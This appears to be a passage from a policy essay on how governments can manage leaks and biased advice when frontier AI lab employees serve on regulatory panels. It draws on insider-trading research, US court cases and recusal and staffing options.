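Bank traders leave the clearest evidence when they misuse secrets, yet most people who trade on secrets seem to go uncaught. *How much insider trading happens in stock markets?* (Patel and Putniņš, 2021) estimates that insider trading preceded one takeover in five and one earnings announcement in twenty, and that the American authorities caught about 15% of it. Because prosecutions leave out undetected cases, Patel and Putniņš modelled two probabilities together: the chance that someone traded on a secret, and the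 chance that the authorities caught a person who did. Their data covered takeovers and earnings announcements from 1996 to 2016, including 453 that led to insider-trading cases.

The exact figure depends on the model's assumptions. But the authorities were more likely to catch an insider trade when prices and trading volumes jumped before the announcement, and leaking a panel's secrets causes no such jump. Unless somebody inside the lab reports the leak, the chance of catching it is probably well below 15%.

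When a leak leaves no trace, reports from insiders may be the best substitute. Patel and Putniņš found that insider trading became less common after the SEC started its whistleblower programme in 2010, and that the authorities caught more of it, though the SEC's resources were also growing. A government could offer similar rewards and protection to lab staff who report a leak. Without them, it should not expect many reports from colleagues. At PwC, nobody seems to have objected to the leaks of the Australian tax plans.

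A panel's small size is an advantage. Insider trading was more likely in takeovers with more financial advisers, presumably because each extra firm could leak the news. With only a dozen members and their officials, a panel has fewer people who could leak, and an investigator would have fewer suspects.

Some secrets also expire quickly, which helps. A start date gives no advantage once the government publishes it, so keeping Maya out of release decisions until then is enough to stop her using it. A rival's method of fixing a fault might stay useful for a year or more. A single waiting period would be too long for the date or too short for the method, so a government would do better to set one for each kind of secret.

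The greatest disadvantage is that nobody can compare the government's side of the barrier with the lab's, as in Matt Clifford's case. A government could reduce this problem by appointing a lab employee only if the lab lets an independent auditor read its records of release decisions and bids for public contracts. Labs could fairly object that these records are among their most sensitive, so the auditor would need its own information barrier.

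The lesson about biased advice comes mostly from auditors and analysts. Researchers checked audits and analysts' ratings for bias, but they could check Maya's advice in the same way only if the government recorded each member's position and put the same questions to independent specialists. But a government can act without measuring the bias. Audits and share recommendations improved after reforms changed who could reward the person making the judgement, and Maya's lab rewards her in much the same way that banks rewarded their analysts.

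### What a clean record shows

Suppose ten advisers each leak one secret, and the government has a one-in-twenty chance of catching each leak. Each leak then has a 0.95 chance of going unnoticed, and the chance that all ten do is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 0.60. So the government would detect no leaks about 60% of the time, even though every adviser had leaked.

A detection rate of one in twenty is realistic for hidden misconduct. The Conversation reported that research from New York University and McGill University found signs of insider trading in a quarter of takeovers, with fewer than 5% leading to litigation. The signs were unusual options trades, which rumours can also cause, so the true detection rate may be higher. At the 15% that Patel and Putniņš estimated, ten leaks would all go unnoticed about 20% of the time. They also cite a study of a different offence, manipulating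 closing share prices, which found that the authorities caught about one case in three hundred. At that rate, ten leaks would all go unnoticed about 97% of the time.

A clean record should therefore change an official's mind only a little. Suppose each leak has a one-in-twenty chance of detection, and she begins by thinking it equally likely that all ten advisers are honest and that all ten have leaked once. Honest advisers always produce a clean record, and the leakers produce one about 60% of the time. After seeing a clean record, she should lower her estimate of the chance that they leaked from 50% to about 37%, which is 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 1). There would have to be 59 leaks for her to have a 95% chance of catching at least one.

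The sums assume that catching one leak doesn't change the chance of catching another. But one discovery often exposes others, as happened with the search of PwC's emails. When discoveries come in clusters, long periods with none are more likely, so a clean record is even weaker evidence.

If one in twenty leaks is detected and the leaker keeps the gain even when caught, leaking loses money on average only if the fine is more than twenty times the gain.

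The government would learn much more from an active search than from an absence of complaints. Suppose an auditor with access to both sides' records has a 50% chance of detecting a leak by any adviser he checks. If all ten advisers on a panel had leaked and he checked three, he would find nothing only one time in eight. Tuch's statistical tests can't replace such an audit, because a panel makes only a few decisions.

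### When a government secret is not property

Even if officials caught a leak, American prosecutors might struggle to find a suitable charge. In *USA v. Blaszczak* (2022), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, considered leaks from the agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. Between 2009 and 2014 an employee told a former colleague, by then a consultant, about planned changes to Medicare's payment rates for treatments and the timing of their announcement. The consultant told a hedge fund, which bet against companies that the changes would hurt.

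The jury acquitted all the defendants of ordinary securities fraud but convicted them of other crimes, including wire fraud and converting something of value that belonged to the government. Wire fraud in a case like this requires a scheme to obtain "money or property". The appeals court upheld the convictions in 2019.

In *Kelly v. United States* (2020), the Supreme Court held that New Jersey officials who had closed lanes leading to a bridge to punish a mayor had abused a regulatory power but had not tried to obtain property. The Justice Department then conceded that the Medicare convictions could not stand either, and in December 2022 the Second Circuit agreed.

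The court contrasted the agency with a newspaper, which gathers information to sell, so someone who takes an unpublished story takes the paper's stock in trade. A regulator doesn't sell its plans. A leak costs it no money directly, and it can still adopt, change or drop the planned rule. The court distinguished an earlier case about the identities of drug informants, which had inherent value to the agency that held them. One of the three judges dissented.

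Under this reasoning, the date and pass mark in Maya's papers would not be property. The ruling binds only the federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. But the Justice Department had already adopted a similar view for its own prosecutors, that government information typically counts as property only if it has economic value in the government's hands. After the concession, prosecutors also dropped their appeal in the case of an employee who had taken a banking regulator's papers on how it would wind up four large banks.

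#### A leaked inspection plan

The closest precedent for leaking a government's test plan comes from auditing. In 2015 KPMG was trying to improve its poor results in inspections by the American audit regulator. Prosecutors said that a senior inspector gave KPMG confidential information about upcoming inspections while she still worked for the regulator, and that after joining the firm she got more from a former colleague. KPMG could then prepare the audits that inspectors would examine, much as a lab could train a model for tests it knew were coming.

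According to SEC Actions' *KPMG Partner, PCAOB Official Guilty Stealing Board Inspection Schedules*, a PCAOB inspector had recused herself from KPMG matters while she sought a job there. Her recusal kept her from making decisions about KPMG but not from passing on information.

She pleaded guilty in 2018 and served eight months in prison. In March 2024 a judge threw out her convictions because inspection plans were not property under the *Blaszczak* ruling (Bloomberg Government, *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out*, 2024). Prosecutors had already dropped their case against two people whom a jury had convicted over the same leaks.

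#### The laws that remain

*Blaszczak* did not make leaks lawful. Other American laws still apply, depending on what the adviser reveals.

| What leaks | Main law against it | Longest prison sentence |
|---|---|---|
| A planned rule or its date | Ethics regulation on non-public information | None |
| The same, if two or more people conspire | Ban on conspiracy to defraud the United States | 5 years |
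| A rival lab's confidential test results | Trade Secrets Act | 1 year |
| Rivals' bids, or the agency's assessment of them | Procurement Integrity Act | 5 years |
| Unpublished official crop information | Ban on leaking crop information | 10 years |

The Trade Secrets Act, in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, would protect Maya's rivals better than it would protect the government. It forbids federal employees to reveal information about a company's trade secrets, processes or operations that they learn through their work, and offenders lose their jobs. It doesn't cover the government's draft rules, because they aren't a company's secrets.

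For bids, the U.S. Code's *Public Contracts* adds civil penalties of up to $50,000 for a person and $500,000 for an organisation for each violation, plus twice any payment involved. The agency can also cancel the purchase or rescind the contract. This is the only law in the table under which a lab could directly lose what it gained. But it protects bids and the process of choosing between them, so it probably wouldn't cover an early hint that a department will want an AI system in two years.

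The conspiracy law still applies after *Blaszczak* because it covers plots to defraud the government of more than property, but it is hard to use. In the KPMG case, a jury acquitted both defendants who stood trial on that charge, and the judge later vacated the inspector's conviction on it so that she would not be worse off than they were. The law also requires at least two people to agree to act, so it would not cover Maya if she used the date at her lab without telling anyone.

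The law on crop information shows that Congress can protect a planned announcement without calling it property. It covers anyone acting for the government who, before the official release, reveals information that could move crop prices or speculates on it. Congress could write a similar law for AI rules. The Congressional Research Service (2023) suggested that Congress might instead extend the fraud laws or pass a general law on insider trading, which the United States lacks. An insider trading law would not cover Maya's lab if the lab only released a model early, because it would not have traded anything.

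Prosecutors are testing how far existing laws reach in the case of Gannon Van Dyke, a soldier whom they accuse of betting on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, after helping to plan it. The charges include theft of government information and wire fraud, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit From Prediction Market*. Van Dyke pleaded not guilty, and his lawyers argue that the plans were not the government's property (Van Voris, 2026).

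At a hearing in October, the judge in Van Dyke's case seemed sceptical of the defence and said the core of the alleged crime was an official's use of confidential information (Fisher 2026, *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet on Nicolas*). She set the trial for 7 December 2026. A conviction would strengthen the law against officials who bet on secrets. It would do less about a lab that uses secrets to plan, partly because a planning meeting would not leave a record of dates and amounts, as Van Dyke's alleged bets did.

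### How much should an adviser sit out?

Recusal could protect the panel from Maya's bias, but only by removing her from the work the government chose her to do. Suppose the panel makes twenty decisions in a year. Three, such as whether to exempt a type of model that only her lab makes, would affect her lab more than others. Twelve concern testing rules that would affect every lab. The other five, such as how to train officials, would hardly affect the labs.

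If Maya recuses herself from every decision that affects her employer, she misses fifteen and keeps the five that least need someone who has tested large models. If she recuses herself only where her lab stands to gain more than its rivals, as the British government asked of Clifford, she misses three and helps decide twelve in which her employer has a large stake. Labs share many interests, including keeping tests cheap, so whether her lab gains more than its rivals is a poor measure of her conflict of interest.

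American law takes the same narrow approach to some members of advisory committees, but its exemption doesn't cover stock, so Maya would need a waiver for the twelve decisions. The exemption also doesn't cover the company's independent contractors, according to the Department of Health and Human Services' *Ethics Training for Special Government Employees*.

The panel could avoid choosing between full and narrow recusal by letting Maya explain but not decide. She would describe how labs run tests, answer questions in front of the other members, and leave before they discussed the draft or its date. She could still slant her explanation, but the others could challenge it and check it with another lab. This arrangement also fits the law on federal advisory committees. ACUS's *Conflict of Interest Requirements for Federal Advisory Committees* (1989) explains that the law requires advice to come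 from the committee's "independent judgment", without inappropriate influence from special interests.

If Maya never sees a draft, she can't warn the panel about mistakes in it. For example, a rule might require a six-month test of a model that its developer replaces after four months. The panel could catch many such mistakes by publishing a draft for comment, but this would give every lab the same early notice.

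### The case for letting advisers keep their jobs

The best argument for dual roles is that few people have tested the largest models before release, and most of those people work for the companies that build the models. Some of what they know isn't written down, such as which tests engineers learn to game and which results change from one run to the next. Without their help, a government might require tests that are expensive and easy to pass.

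Knowledge of AI also goes out of date quickly. A retired judge can still explain the law of contract, but an engineer who left a lab two years ago may not know how its current models work. An adviser who spends half her week at a lab keeps up with the technology in a way that a full-time official may not.

Finally, people with valuable shares are unlikely to give them up for a government job, as Scott Kupor argued about the Tech Force. The post might then go to someone less able or already rich.

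The evidence for these claims is uneven. Kupor's account of recruits' pay is credible because he hires them, but he advocates for the programme. The Navy's new unit had far more applicants than places, so many technologists will serve if they can keep their careers. Nobody knows how many would have served on stricter terms.

No study seems to compare rules written with lab employees to rules written without them. The Army has not published enough for outsiders to judge whether its technology executives gave better advice than full-time officials would have. Audit firms kept most of their expertise after the ban by advising other companies, but governments have no equally simple substitute, because they cannot get a frontier lab's unpublished methods elsewhere.

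The argument from scarcity therefore supports giving governments access to lab employees, but it doesn't show that those employees need confidential papers or a vote. The argument from pay raises a money problem, part of which the government could solve directly. If Maya would forfeit $2 million of shares by resigning, the government could pay her that amount. Voters might dislike the payment, but they could see it. A rule slanted in her lab's favour could do the public more harm without anyone noticing.

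The strongest of the three arguments for advisers keeping a link with a lab is that it keeps their knowledge current, but an engineer on unpaid leave loses much of that advantage. After two years at an agency, she may be as out of date as a colleague who resigned the day her leave began.

### Five arrangements for Maya

A government that wants Maya's help could choose among at least five arrangements. Nobody has tested them on AI advisers, so the table gives the likely effect of each based on evidence from other fields.

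| Arrangement | Leaks | Biased advice | Access to expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier with recusal | Fewer leaks to colleagues, but Maya can use what she knows | Remains wherever she takes part | Current, but full recusal removes most of it |
| Unpaid leave with stock kept | Lower during leave, higher when she returns | Remains, through her shares and her old job | Full-time, slowly going out of date |
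| Resignation, divestment and a cooling-off period | Low, if the wait outlasts the secrets | Much lower, though old loyalties and hopes of a new job remain | Good at first, but fewer people accept |
| Open representative seat without confidential access | Close to none | Remains, but everyone can see the interest | Current, but she can't comment on secret drafts |
| In-house experts | Low until they leave for a lab | Lowest, though some may want lab jobs | Depends on pay and on access to models |

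With a barrier and recusal, Maya would divide her week between the panel and the lab. The lab may be unwilling to follow the law firms' standard, because Maya heads its testing team and would have to stay out of every release decision that the panel's papers might affect. If the lab keeps her in those decisions, the barrier depends on her ignoring a date she knows, and the experiments on judges and students suggest she would often fail.

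Unpaid leave, the model used by the Tech Force, removes the weekly switch between roles. Maya would have no release to plan while she worked for the government, so she could not use the date by accident. A former colleague could still call her. She would return to the lab with everything she had learned, and the lab could ask her to use it. The government could reduce that risk by barring her from release decisions until it had published the rules. Her advice would remain suspect throughout her leave, because she would still own shares in the lab and could return to her old job.

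Resignation with divestment would end her pay from the lab. She would still believe that labs should test their own models, though time away from the lab might help, since agents in Moore and colleagues' experiment who had never met their clients seemed less biased. A cooling-off period after government service would make the start date useless by the time she could take it to a new employer. It would also weaken the temptation to please a lab that might hire her, which seems to have affected the analysts whom Serafeim and Wu studied. Fewer people would accept the post if the wait were longer. The KPMG case shows that the ban should also cover contact with old colleagues, since the inspector still received information after she left the regulator.

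In an open representative seat, Maya would speak for AI developers and receive only papers that the government was willing to publish, so she could leak nothing important unless another member confided in her. She would be at least as biased as before, and might argue harder for the labs because that was now her job. But the panel would know whom she represented, and could ask a representative of outside testers to reply. It would need at least one independent member skilled enough to tell when she was exaggerating, because the coin-jar experiments suggest that people who know about an adviser's interest may still discount her advice too little.

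Many federal ethics laws would not bind the adviser, as the Office of Government Ethics told agencies in 2003. The committee's staff would therefore have to control the papers as strictly as a bank controls its deal files, even if officials came to trust her.

In-house experts would work for the government full-time and have no lab employer to favour. They could read draft rules and rival labs' results without returning to a lab job each week. But a lab can refuse to submit a model for testing, as Anthropic reportedly did in Britain. Experts who can't examine new models will fall behind, so a government that relied on in-house experts would need a legal right to test those models.

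In-house staff can leak too. The inspector in the KPMG case worked full-time for a regulator and gave information to the firm she hoped to join. Labs can pay far more than governments, so many government testers will receive job offers from them. The government could require testers to report job talks with a lab and then cut off their access to files on every lab, which the regulator's recusal rule did not do.
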